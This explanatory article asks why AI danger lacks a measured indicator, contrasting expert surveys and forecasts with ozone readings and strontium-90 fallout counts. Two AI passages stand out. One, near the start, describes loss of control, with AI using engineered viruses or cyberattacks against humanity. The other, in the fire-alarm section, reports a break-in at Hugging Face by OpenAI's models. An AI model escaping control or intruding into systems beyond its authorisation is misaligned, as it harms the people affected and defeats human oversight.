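# Why AI danger has no measured indicator like ozone readings or radiation counts

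## What an indicator of danger is, and why AI is said to lack one

An indicator of danger is a quantity that people measure repeatedly and treat as a sign of how large a danger is. Several twentieth-century dangers had one. Scientists could measure the thinning of the ozone layer and the radiation left by nuclear tests, and they could calculate the chance of an asteroid striking the Earth from telescope observations. Anyone with the equipment could check a result by repeating the work. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has no such indicator. Researchers infer the danger from tests of AI systems, the pace at which test results improve, incidents, and arguments about what more powerful systems would do, and they disagree widely about how large the danger is.

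The gravest harms people fear from AI fall into two groups, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people use an AI system to do damage that would otherwise be harder or impossible for them. Loss of control means the system pursues goals its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Both could involve much the same methods. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who lists engineered viruses and cyberattacks as ways an AI system might get rid of humanity. A human attacker would want these too.

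A capability is what an AI system can do when somebody uses it well, whether or not it does so in practice. An evaluation tests a system's capability or conduct under set conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A trend is a pattern in results collected over several years, such as the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. None of these is itself a statement about danger. A test may show that a system finds flaws in software, but concluding that systems like it could shut down a country's hospitals takes an argument, with premises about attackers, defenders and future systems that people can reject. Every indicator of danger relies on some argument of this kind, but the case for AI danger relies on it far more.

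### The missing fire alarm

The best-known account of what AI lacks is a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. He began with an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to feign indifference. When three ordinary participants sat together, five of the eight groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. These figures are Yudkowsky's, as quoted in a long reply by Katja Grace (2021), who studies expert opinion on AI.

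In Yudkowsky's interpretation, the groups had all the evidence they needed, but each person glanced at the others, saw calm faces, and did not want to be the one who panicked. Most fire alarms go off when nothing is burning, so an alarm bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. It still gets such people out of the building because it creates common knowledge. Everybody hears it and knows that the others hear it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

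Yudkowsky did not expect undeniable signs that AGI is near. He argued that when a machine does something impressive, such as playing chess well, observers learn partly that AI has advanced and partly that the task was easier than they had thought, and they can always dispute the proportions. He also found little foresight among the people closest to earlier inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he ran one. Yudkowsky concluded that people who put off safety work until the signs are undeniable will still be waiting when AGI arrives.

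His essay is about the arrival of AGI, which is a narrower subject than danger. Two people could agree that AGI was a year away and still disagree about whether it would hurt anyone. His alarm would signal only that AGI was near, so an indicator of danger would also have to show whether AGI was likely to cause harm.

Grace accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doubts that alarms solve this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing too, and people sitting among unconcerned actors still stayed in their seats. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals, though she is unsure how far social awkwardness explains the deaths. She thinks alarms help in simpler ways. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, or are backed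 by an evacuation rule that an authority wrote long before, when writing it didn't make anyone look afraid. They also give a cautious person something impersonal to point to, much as a hypochondriac with a pulse oximeter is easier to believe because someone else made the device.

An oximeter is closer to an indicator than a fire alarm is, because it gives a graded reading, can be used to persuade people one at a time, and needs no dramatic threshold. Grace expects concern about AI to grow gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people speak early, put up with the embarrassment, and are followed by others. She reads the history of recombinant DNA in this way. A few scientists worried about certain experiments, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference even though colleagues opposed them to the end. She adds that fire alarms have to be built, so if AI has none, one reason is that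 nobody has built one.

Yudkowsky's prediction that signs of AGI would be disputed has held up well. As *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* recounts, AI systems have passed the benchmarks that people once proposed as warnings, and few observers took this to mean that AGI was imminent. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that the company's new model, Astra, might open the era of AGI. There is no agreed test for whether he is right.

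The idea that people would do nothing until the end has held up less well. The release of ChatGPT drew public attention to AI and led to more work on safety. In September 2026 several insiders did roughly what Grace had described. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, answered that he too put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Within days the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about a slower pace, Sam Altman to his staff and Dario Amodei in public.

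This favours Grace, though not decisively. Yudkowsky had allowed that alarm might spread shortly before the end, and a sceptic of both would point out that the outcry followed an incident, a break-in by OpenAI's models at another company, Hugging Face, and not a measurement. Opinion polls are also hard to interpret. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports second-hand that 53% of the 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. People can tell a pollster this without embarrassment, so the result fits Yudkowsky's picture of private worry and public calm, but it fits equally well if people agreed with a grim statement and gave it no further thought.

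Grace's account makes one prediction that can be checked against surveys, in which AI researchers have been stating their level of worry for a decade. She writes that when people smell smoke, each says how worried they are, the others adjust, somebody goes to look, and the group ends up more or less agreed.

### How far the experts disagree

Grace has led the main survey of this kind four times since 2016, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The newest round came out in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the details. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The central question was how likely future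 progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

Individual answers varied widely around the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. In the 2023 round, the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. There is little sign that the respondents have compared their reasoning and converged.

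In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its panel for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. The median AI expert answered 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by the end of the century, Insider.gr reports. The panel's superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave medians of 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same dates. Both groups roughly doubled their figures when told to assume rapid progress in AI. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) notes that such forecasts "vary wildly" and lists the expert medians for 2030 and 2050 alongside Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades.

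The institute's numbers are lower than Grace's, even though killing a tenth of humanity is less extreme than extinction. Some of the gap must come from the wording, since Grace's question sets no deadline and also counts a permanent loss of power that most people might survive. The rest presumably comes from who answers and how used they are to working with small probabilities.

Wording strongly affects the answers in these surveys. Grace's team asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance by 2042. It asked others when machines could take over every occupation, and they gave an even chance by 2098. The team cannot fully explain the 56-year gap between two such similar events. Yudkowsky had cited the same discrepancy in the first round as a sign that respondents had no real model of the future. The definition of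 catastrophe also affects the results. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts convened by researchers at MIT judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but losses of 100 billion dollars were enough to count as one.

The choice of people matters as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a slightly altered version of Grace's question, asked of a Harvard audience before an event they had come to on the subject. Grace's own sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to, and this could lower her result. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more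 sceptical of explosive progress than researchers in the companies. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, put an open question to more than 4,000 researchers, and only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, according to RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This does not contradict a median of 10%, because a person can think a disaster fairly possible and still worry more about misinformation or jobs.

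Some individual insiders give even higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

### Six questions for judging an indicator

Six questions help in judging any quantity proposed as an indicator. The survey figures are a useful first case because they rate poorly on most of these questions.

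1. Does the quantity lie on the causal path to the harm? Smoke does: the fire makes it, and it chokes people. A researcher's probability lies off the path, and can double while every AI system stays exactly as it was.

2. Is its unit stable over time? A reading of 10 should mean the same thing next year as this year. When the median in Grace's survey went from 5% to 10%, the danger may have grown, or the mood may have changed, or a different set of people may have replied. The figure alone cannot separate these.

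3. Can outsiders repeat it? Anybody can send out the questionnaire again. At Harvard the answer came to about 50%. The researchers behind *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the question to 241 AI models, with the result that their title announces. Since such models learn from human writing, their answer is hardly an independent check on human opinion. An outsider can repeat the procedure, then, but has no means of telling which result is the faulty one.

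4. Is the thing measured unaffected by being measured? Detecting smoke does not put out the fire. A forecast of catastrophe may prompt the very rules that prevent it, and some forecasters will allow for this when they answer. Williams states his condition openly. Grace's question leaves each respondent to choose one.

5. Is the link from reading to harm known? For a poison, scientists can establish a dose-response relation, the known link between the amount of an exposure and the amount of harm it causes. The equivalent for a forecaster is a track record, in which events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out the obstacle: the usual way to score a forecast is to set a deadline and wait, which is little use when the event is everyone's death. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* draws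 the harsher conclusion that no validated method stands behind these numbers and that governments should not act on them. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying a way round, a dashboard on which AI models also forecast smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. Those can be scored. Whether skill at predicting them carries over to extinction is anyone's guess.

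6. Is there an agreed level at which to act? Many frameworks for managing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, IDM notes, and the MIT panel's answers are above that line for most of its categories. AI researchers have no such line in common. Grace's team asked them which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and Portfolio gives the result: 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. These are the same researchers whose median estimate for extinction or something comparably bad was 10%.

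## Ozone readings and the 1987 Montreal Protocol

Ozone readings do much better on these questions than survey answers. Nearly 90% of ozone lies in the stratosphere, ten to fifty kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, a band of ultraviolet light. According to IISD's policy brief *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, more UV-B at ground level would lead to skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. The amount of ozone is therefore part of the causal chain leading to these harms. It can also be measured as a length. If all the ozone above a weather station were brought down to the ground, at standard temperature and pressure, it would form a layer about 3 mm thick. One Dobson unit (DU) is 0.01 mm of such a layer, so 3 mm is 300 DU, and a reading of 300 DU meant the same in 1957 as it does now.

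Scientists nearly overlooked the Antarctic readings that made ozone loss famous. Writers still disagree about how much those readings influenced the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited the chemicals that destroy ozone.

### Measuring ozone from the ground

The British physicist Gordon Dobson invented the standard instrument for measuring ozone, the Dobson spectrophotometer, in 1924. It compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, a shorter one that ozone absorbs strongly and a longer one that it absorbs weakly. *Operations Handbook* (Komhyr and Evans, 2008) gives the example of 305.5 and 325.4 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Above the atmosphere, sunlight contains the two wavelengths in an almost constant ratio. The more ozone the light passes through, the weaker the shorter wavelength becomes relative to the longer one.

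Inside the instrument, a prism spreads the light into a spectrum, and narrow slits pick out the two wavelengths. The longer one, which is brighter, also passes through a coated quartz wedge that lets less light through towards its thick end. A spinning wheel sends the two beams to a light detector in turn. If one is brighter, the detector's current pulses and a needle moves off zero. The operator turns a dial to slide the wedge until it dims the stronger beam to match the weaker, which stops the pulsing and returns the needle to zero. A calibration table then converts the dial's position into the ratio of the two beams' brightness, so the operator doesn't need to know how bright either beam is.

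The step from this ratio to an amount of ozone is an absorption formula. For a single wavelength, NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, gives it in its simplest form as:

log I = log I₀ − αμX − βm − δ sec Z

I₀ is the intensity of the light above the atmosphere, I is its intensity at the ground, and X is the amount of ozone overhead. The coefficient α measures how strongly ozone absorbs light at the measured wavelength, while β and δ measure how strongly air molecules and dust scatter it. When the sun is at an angle Z from the vertical, μ, m and sec Z are the ratios of the light's slanted path to a vertical path through the ozone layer, the air and the dust, respectively.

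Writing the equation once for each wavelength, with a prime (′) for the longer one, then subtracting and solving for X gives:

X = [N − (β − β′)m − (δ − δ′) sec Z] / [(α − α′)μ], where N = log(I₀/I₀′) − log(I/I′)

The dial reading gives N. When the sun is low, μ and m might both be 2.5, and if the air is clean, dust can be ignored. For the wavelength pair above, α − α′ is roughly 1.8 per centimetre of ozone and β − β′ is roughly 0.11. If N is 1.625, air molecules account for 0.11 × 2.5 = 0.275, which leaves 1.35 for ozone. Dividing by 1.8 × 2.5 = 4.5 gives 0.30 cm, or 300 DU. If N is 1.175 on another day with the sun at the same height, the result is 0.90 / 4.5 = 0.20 cm, or 200 DU. Because the scale is logarithmic, the shorter wavelength is nearly three times as strong relative to the longer one at 200 DU as at 300 DU, so an instrument doesn't need to be exceptionally precise to detect the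 loss.

Dust interferes with ozone readings, and observers have no satisfactory way of estimating its scattering coefficient. They therefore normally measure two pairs of wavelengths and subtract one result from the other. Dust scatters both pairs about equally, so the subtraction nearly cancels its effect.

An operator must also know the ratio I₀/I₀′, which nobody can measure directly from the ground. Stations obtain it by making special observations of the sun, using lamps, or placing their instrument beside a calibrated one. The handbook recommends lamp tests about once a month and a comparison with a standard instrument every four years. *Final Dobson Spectrophotometer Data Processing Using Re-Evaluated Instrument Constants* reports that instrument 83, the reference for the network, has maintained a long-term precision of better than 1% since 1962.

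NOAA's *Field Operations and Calibrations* says that international comparisons made the network's calibrations far more consistent, but that it was unclear how closely stations followed the handbook in their daily work. According to Redondas (2015), readings from the Dobson and a newer design, the Brewer spectrophotometer, differed by 4% when observers set them side by side. New absorption coefficients removed that gap, though a smaller seasonal difference remained.

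Scientists have also used the network to identify a false reading. In 1958 observers at Dumont d'Urville, a French station in Antarctica, used photographic plates and reported spring ozone levels of 110 to 120 DU. Some people later cited this as proof that ozone had collapsed before industry could have caused it. NOAA rejects the readings because Dobson instruments elsewhere in Antarctica recorded no similarly low values that year.

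### The Halley record and the forecast

The British Antarctic Survey began measuring ozone at its Halley station in 1957, when a normal Antarctic spring value was around 300 DU. For years the staff wrote the readings on sheets of paper that nobody processed. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by UKRI, the UK's public research funder, describes how Jonathan Shanklin, whom the Survey hired in 1977, worked through the backlog. The Survey was planning an open day, and visitors were likely to ask whether Concorde's exhaust or the gases in spray cans were harming the ozone layer. Shanklin compared the latest year's figures with those from a decade or more earlier. He expected them to match, which would let him reassure people, but they did not.

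By 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Other accounts give slightly different figures because they compare different years. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, 1986) puts the October average for 1980–84 about 30% below that for 1957–73. The fall occurred only in spring and far exceeded the normal climate variation there.

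Scientists had expected some ozone loss, but far less than was measured at Halley. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a little of it can destroy a great deal of ozone. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that models of the time predicted a global loss of about 1% a decade, visible first at a height of around 40 km. One per cent of 300 DU is 3 DU, about the error of the best instruments, whereas Halley had lost about 100 DU.

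The comparison is a little unfair, since the forecast was a global average and Halley is one place in one season. But Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, pointed out that the forecasts themselves came from one-dimensional models for a latitude of 30° north, which researchers accepted by default as estimates for the whole planet. The models were also wrong about the height of the loss. Solomon and colleagues used balloon data to show that most of the Antarctic loss lay between 10 and 20 km.

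### How the reading was nearly missed

Satellites had measured Antarctic ozone since 1970. The first instrument sometimes gave very low values there, and nobody could tell whether they were errors. In October 1978 NASA launched two better instruments on the Nimbus-7 satellite, but within a year contaminants had settled on their optics, and an expert panel judged the instruments unfit to detect changes as small as the models predicted. The team at NASA's Goddard centre found a remedy around 1983, but its computers were slow and it was working about nine months behind.

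The satellite data for October 1983 were therefore still pending when Shanklin wrote to NASA that month. He reported about 200 DU at Halley, asked whether satellites could confirm it, and wondered whether the 1982 eruption of El Chichón was responsible. His letter went to Wallops, a NASA site that measured ozone from the ground, balloons and rockets. An official there replied in November that he had passed it to a colleague. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data at Goddard, know of no record that the letter reached Goddard.

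Shigeru Chubachi found unusually low ozone in 1982 at Syowa, a Japanese station in Antarctica. He presented his results at a conference in Greece in 1984, but they drew little notice. According to a reader's comment on the RealClimate blog post *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017), people at the conference told Chubachi to check his calibration.

Goddard processed the October 1983 data in June 1984, according to Bhartia and McPeters, or from August, according to Gavin. The software flagged an unusual number of Antarctic values. It calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 DU. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it marked them as suspect. Gavin puts the flag level at 180 DU. The 180 and 200 DU figures may be compatible if the software accepted values slightly below its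 lowest profile, but neither account explains the difference.

The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled out a fault. It then looked for a ground reading. The South Pole station had a good reputation, and its published value for October 1983 was a normal 300 DU or so, about twice the satellite's. That value was wrong. Gavin writes that the station's staff had read the wrong channels on the instrument, while Bhartia and McPeters say only that the cause was presumably an operator's error. Halley's figures could have shown which reading was right, but the British had not sent them to the shared archive in Canada whose printed volumes NASA was using.

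Goddard received new South Pole readings directly in October 1984, and they agreed with the satellite data. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published their paper in *Nature* in May 1985. At the Prague conference, NASA's scientists showed their map of the ozone loss, and in November *The New York Times* printed one of their images. By then people were calling the region of thin ozone a hole.

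NASA's software flagged the low values and kept them, and the team had begun to investigate nearly a year before the British paper appeared. But a story became popular that the computers had thrown the values away and that NASA's scientists found them only after reading the paper. Benedick (2005), the treaty's chief US negotiator, repeated part of this story in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, telling the US Senate that satellite computers had automatically rejected the readings. He also described Halley's ground measurements as balloon data.

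Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and Farman's account is more critical. In a British Library interview, which a reader quotes under Gavin's post, he said that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. But he also thought NASA knew of the problem by about January 1985, before his paper came out. The December 1984 abstract supports NASA's account and is better evidence than anyone's memory.

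NASA still did not discover the ozone hole. Bhartia and McPeters say low readings alone were no surprise because satellites had recorded values near 200 Dobson units (DU) over Antarctica since 1970, though Gavin says nobody had seen a value below 200 DU before 1983. The British had more than 25 years of readings from one place, and these showed a decline.

Gavin blames the delay more on poor communication between groups than on too much trust in software. He thinks NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would soon have reported the hole if the British had not, with much the same effect on the treaty. UKRI cites a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the Protocol would have come five to ten years later without the British discovery. That estimate is hard to believe, because NASA had a map and a conference abstract in 1984. Outsiders could repeat an ozone reading, but for a year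 and a half the people who had parts of the evidence mostly did not know about each other.

### From detection to cause

Scientists could not tell from the ozone readings at Halley why the layer had thinned. Gavin lists three explanations that were still open in 1985: chlorine from CFCs might be destroying the ozone, ozone-poor air might be rising from below, or the loss might follow the solar cycle.

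Farman and his colleagues favoured chlorine as the explanation for the ozone loss. They had found no change in the winds or temperatures of the lower stratosphere, which counted against rising air as the cause, and they suggested that extreme cold made the region unusually sensitive to chlorine. Their chemistry was incomplete, because Solomon and colleagues showed in 1986 that reactions between gases, as then understood, could not produce such losses. They proposed that the reactions took place on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds, which are common in the Antarctic winter. Much of the chlorine in the stratosphere sits in two compounds that are fairly harmless to ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. On cloud particles these can react with each other and release chlorine in a form that destroys ozone once sunlight returns. This would explain why the loss came in spring and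 why it was so much worse over Antarctica than elsewhere.

In August and September 1987 an expedition tested the chlorine explanation by measuring the chemicals inside the ozone hole, using balloons, satellites, a DC-8 airliner converted into a laboratory and a modified U-2 spy plane. Its preliminary results showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss up to that time. Gavin calls the expedition's evidence definitive.

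Those results came out about two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. In March 1988 an international panel published a review of the expedition's measurements and all the earlier ones. The panel concluded that CFCs and halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, had caused the Antarctic hole. It also found that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986. Scientists had detected the hole more than two years before the treaty but established its cause only after the signing.

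### Theory or the hole

Benedick stresses that the treaty imposed real costs to prevent a danger that was still theoretical. By his account, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss outside the polar regions, and the models predicted none for at least another twenty years at existing levels of emissions. The available ground-level UV-B readings showed a decrease. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause.

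Others give the ozone hole far more credit for the protocol. UKRI says the British research "led directly to the 1987 Montreal protocol", and according to the IISD brief, the discovery spurred governments on. Shanklin thinks it helped that scientists could show politicians a picture, and that the word "cancer" made ozone a matter of public health.

Both sides have an interest in their version of events. Benedick negotiated the treaty, and he also argued in his testimony that governments may have to act on global threats before major questions are settled. That argument is stronger if the negotiators had little proof. UKRI has an interest because it helps pay for the British Antarctic Survey. The IISD brief also wrongly lists the American ban on most CFC aerosols as a response to the hole, although the ban dates from the late 1970s.

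Consumers and governments began to act before the ozone hole was reported. Press coverage of the theory that CFCs deplete ozone persuaded so many Americans to give up CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978 that the market collapsed before any regulation, as Benedick told the American Physical Society in 2001. In 1977 Congress allowed the government to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere, so officials did not have to prove damage first. The United Nations Environment Programme adopted a plan for ozone research the same year and decided in 1981 to draft a treaty. The treaty, called the Vienna Convention, was ready in March 1985, two months before the Halley paper.

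The Vienna Convention set no limits on chemicals, though. Governments agreed on those two and a half years later, after the hole had become news around the world. Benedick's evidence shows that the negotiators did not need the hole to make their scientific case, but it may still have influenced them, and he himself calls it alarming. Bhartia and McPeters take a middle view that fits the dates well. They say the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing but greatly helped the public and policymakers accept the treaty's requirements.

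Britain's behaviour is a reason not to give the ozone reading too much credit. British scientists had found the hole, but in 1985 their government still opposed strong controls and, according to Benedick, stopped funding the Antarctic research for what he considers obvious political motives. American chemical manufacturers, who hoped controls would prove unnecessary but wanted the question settled, replaced the funding. In September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began, an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international limits. Benedick attributes this to the growing scientific consensus. Scientists were by then discussing the hole as well as the theory, and nobody can now separate the effects of the two.

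### How later evidence tightened the controls

The readings had a clearer effect after 1987. The first version of the Protocol covered eight chemicals and limited, but did not end, their production and consumption. (Some people now propose similar limits on computing power.) The 1988 review showed that the models behind the Protocol's limits had failed to predict the hole and had underestimated losses elsewhere. Scientists also calculated that holding chlorine and bromine at their existing levels would make the hole permanent.

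This gave the negotiators something close to an agreed level for action, measured in parts per billion of chlorine rather than Dobson units. The natural level over Antarctica is 0.6 parts per billion. Benedick explains that chlorine had risen for decades with no visible effect on ozone until it passed about 2 parts per billion and the spring collapse began. By the late 1980s it had reached 3. Countries would have to bring it back down to 2 or less for the ozone layer to recover. Ozone readings alone would therefore have been a poor early warning, because they looked normal while chlorine more than tripled. Only chlorine measurements, together with a theory of chlorine's effects, could have shown the danger building up.

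Governments amended the treaty in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992, and brought forward the phase-out dates. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90, and countries phased out CFCs worldwide by 2010. An amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced some of the older gases and do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. Measurement also helped enforce the rules. When scientists noticed that CFCs in the air were declining more slowly than they should, they traced the excess to a source in China, and Shanklin says the Chinese government took action.

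A scientific panel assesses the ozone layer for the treaty's members every four years. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) presents the newest edition, whose executive summary is out and whose full report is due at the end of 2026. In the last complete edition, from 2022, the panel projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies remain in place. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000.

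The hole still varies greatly from year to year. Scientists define it as the area with less than 220 DU of ozone overhead (Rediff, *Ozone Layer Healing*, 2026). The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 the hole averaged 25 million square kilometres during its worst weeks, the seventh-largest area in 48 years of records. Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026) gives that year's lowest reading over the South Pole as 105 DU, compared with a record low of 92 DU in 2006.

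An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, prolonged the ozone loss in 2026, so the size of that year's hole does not mean that the treaty is failing. Paul Newman, a NASA researcher quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. But weather can also make the hole smaller, so the causes of the recovery must be established as carefully as those of the loss were. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier evidence for recovery, which came largely from observations and broad comparisons with models, as compelling. It goes further by applying fingerprinting, a method that looks in the data for the pattern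 each possible cause would leave.

The ozone layer may also recover later than forecast. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5% would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that industrial emissions are now delaying the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that such leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

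## Radiation counts from nuclear fallout

Fallout is the radioactive debris that comes down after a nuclear explosion. According to *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing*, governments' open-air nuclear tests had a combined power of 545 megatons, equal to about 40,000 Hiroshima bombs. Scientists could measure the debris in a fixed unit, as they could ozone, and trace it into people's bodies. But the US agency that did much of the measuring also ran the tests, and nobody knew how much harm a small dose of radiation did.

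### Strontium-90, from bomb to bone

Strontium-90 was the fallout product that caused the most concern in the 1950s. It behaves chemically much like calcium, so it passes from soil to grass to cows to milk, and the body builds it into bones and teeth. Its half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay, is 28.9 years. Each decay releases a fast electron, or beta particle, which can damage nearby bone marrow. Strontium-90 is therefore part of the causal chain leading to the diseases that people feared, chiefly leukaemia and bone cancer.

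Strontium-90 gives off only beta particles, so a laboratory has to separate it chemically from the rest of a sample before counting its decays. A more sensitive method is to extract yttrium-90, the radioactive isotope it decays into, and count that instead. *Applications of PERALS-Alpha Spectrometry for the Investigation of Radionuclides in Water Samples* notes that even techniques promoted as fast are laborious.

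Strontium-90 travels with calcium, so scientists express it as a ratio to calcium. One strontium unit is one picocurie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, and a picocurie is 2.2 decays a minute. The same unit appears as the "Sunshine unit" in RAND (1953), the records of a 1953 conference.

Suppose a litre of milk contains 1.2 grams of calcium, and a laboratory finds 26.4 strontium-90 decays a minute after correcting for background radiation and for decays the detector missed. One picocurie is about 2.2 decays a minute, so the milk contains 12 picocuries. That is 10 picocuries per gram of calcium, or 10 strontium units. The body takes up strontium less readily than calcium. If new bone has half the milk's ratio of strontium to calcium, a child drinking this milk would form bone at 5 units. If the child excreted none of the strontium, radioactive decay would reduce this to 2.5 units after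 28.9 years. The US National Academy of Sciences put the safe maximum for a person at 100 units.

A reading could not show how much fallout was still on its way. Large bombs threw debris into the stratosphere, and it took years to come down. A working paper by UN staff and a group of scientists, the United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), contains a simple model of this. The scientists assumed that a tenth of the strontium-90 in the stratosphere falls each year and that 2.5% of all strontium-90 decays each year. If testing had stopped for good at the end of 1958, the average deposit on the ground where people live, in millicuries per square kilometre, would have been:

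F(t) = 40e^(−0.025t) − 30e^(−0.125t)

Here t is the number of years since the end of 1958. The deposit starts at 10, peaks at about 23 after 13 years, and then slowly declines, so contamination of the ground would have more than doubled even without further tests. The timing was uncertain because published estimates of the share that falls each year ranged from 7% to 20%. The group therefore assigned each year of testing a "dose commitment", meaning all the radiation people would ever receive because of it.

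### Counting in bones, milk and teeth

In 1953 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed and tested the country's nuclear weapons, began Project Sunshine, a secret worldwide survey of strontium-90. Laboratories at the University of Chicago, Columbia University and the AEC's New York office analysed soil, alfalfa, dairy products, rain and human bone, including samples from about 20 foreign countries. The Chicago group had finished around 100 samples by December 1953. The early ones included Wisconsin cheese, clam shells from Long Island, a Montana cat and a stillborn baby from Chicago.

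The researchers especially wanted the bones of infants and toddlers, because growing bone takes up the most strontium. They could not openly ask for human remains while the study was classified, as the Houston Press explains. Willard Libby, the chemist who directed the project, told a meeting in 1955 that anyone who knew "how to do a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country. The project became public in 1956, but the scandal continued. In June 2001 the Australian government began investigating whether researchers had received the remains of Australian babies without their parents' permission, according to ABC News' *World Wakes Up to Horrific Scientific History* (2001). The secrecy probably also weakened the science, because researchers who have to take whatever bodies they can get cannot choose a representative sample.

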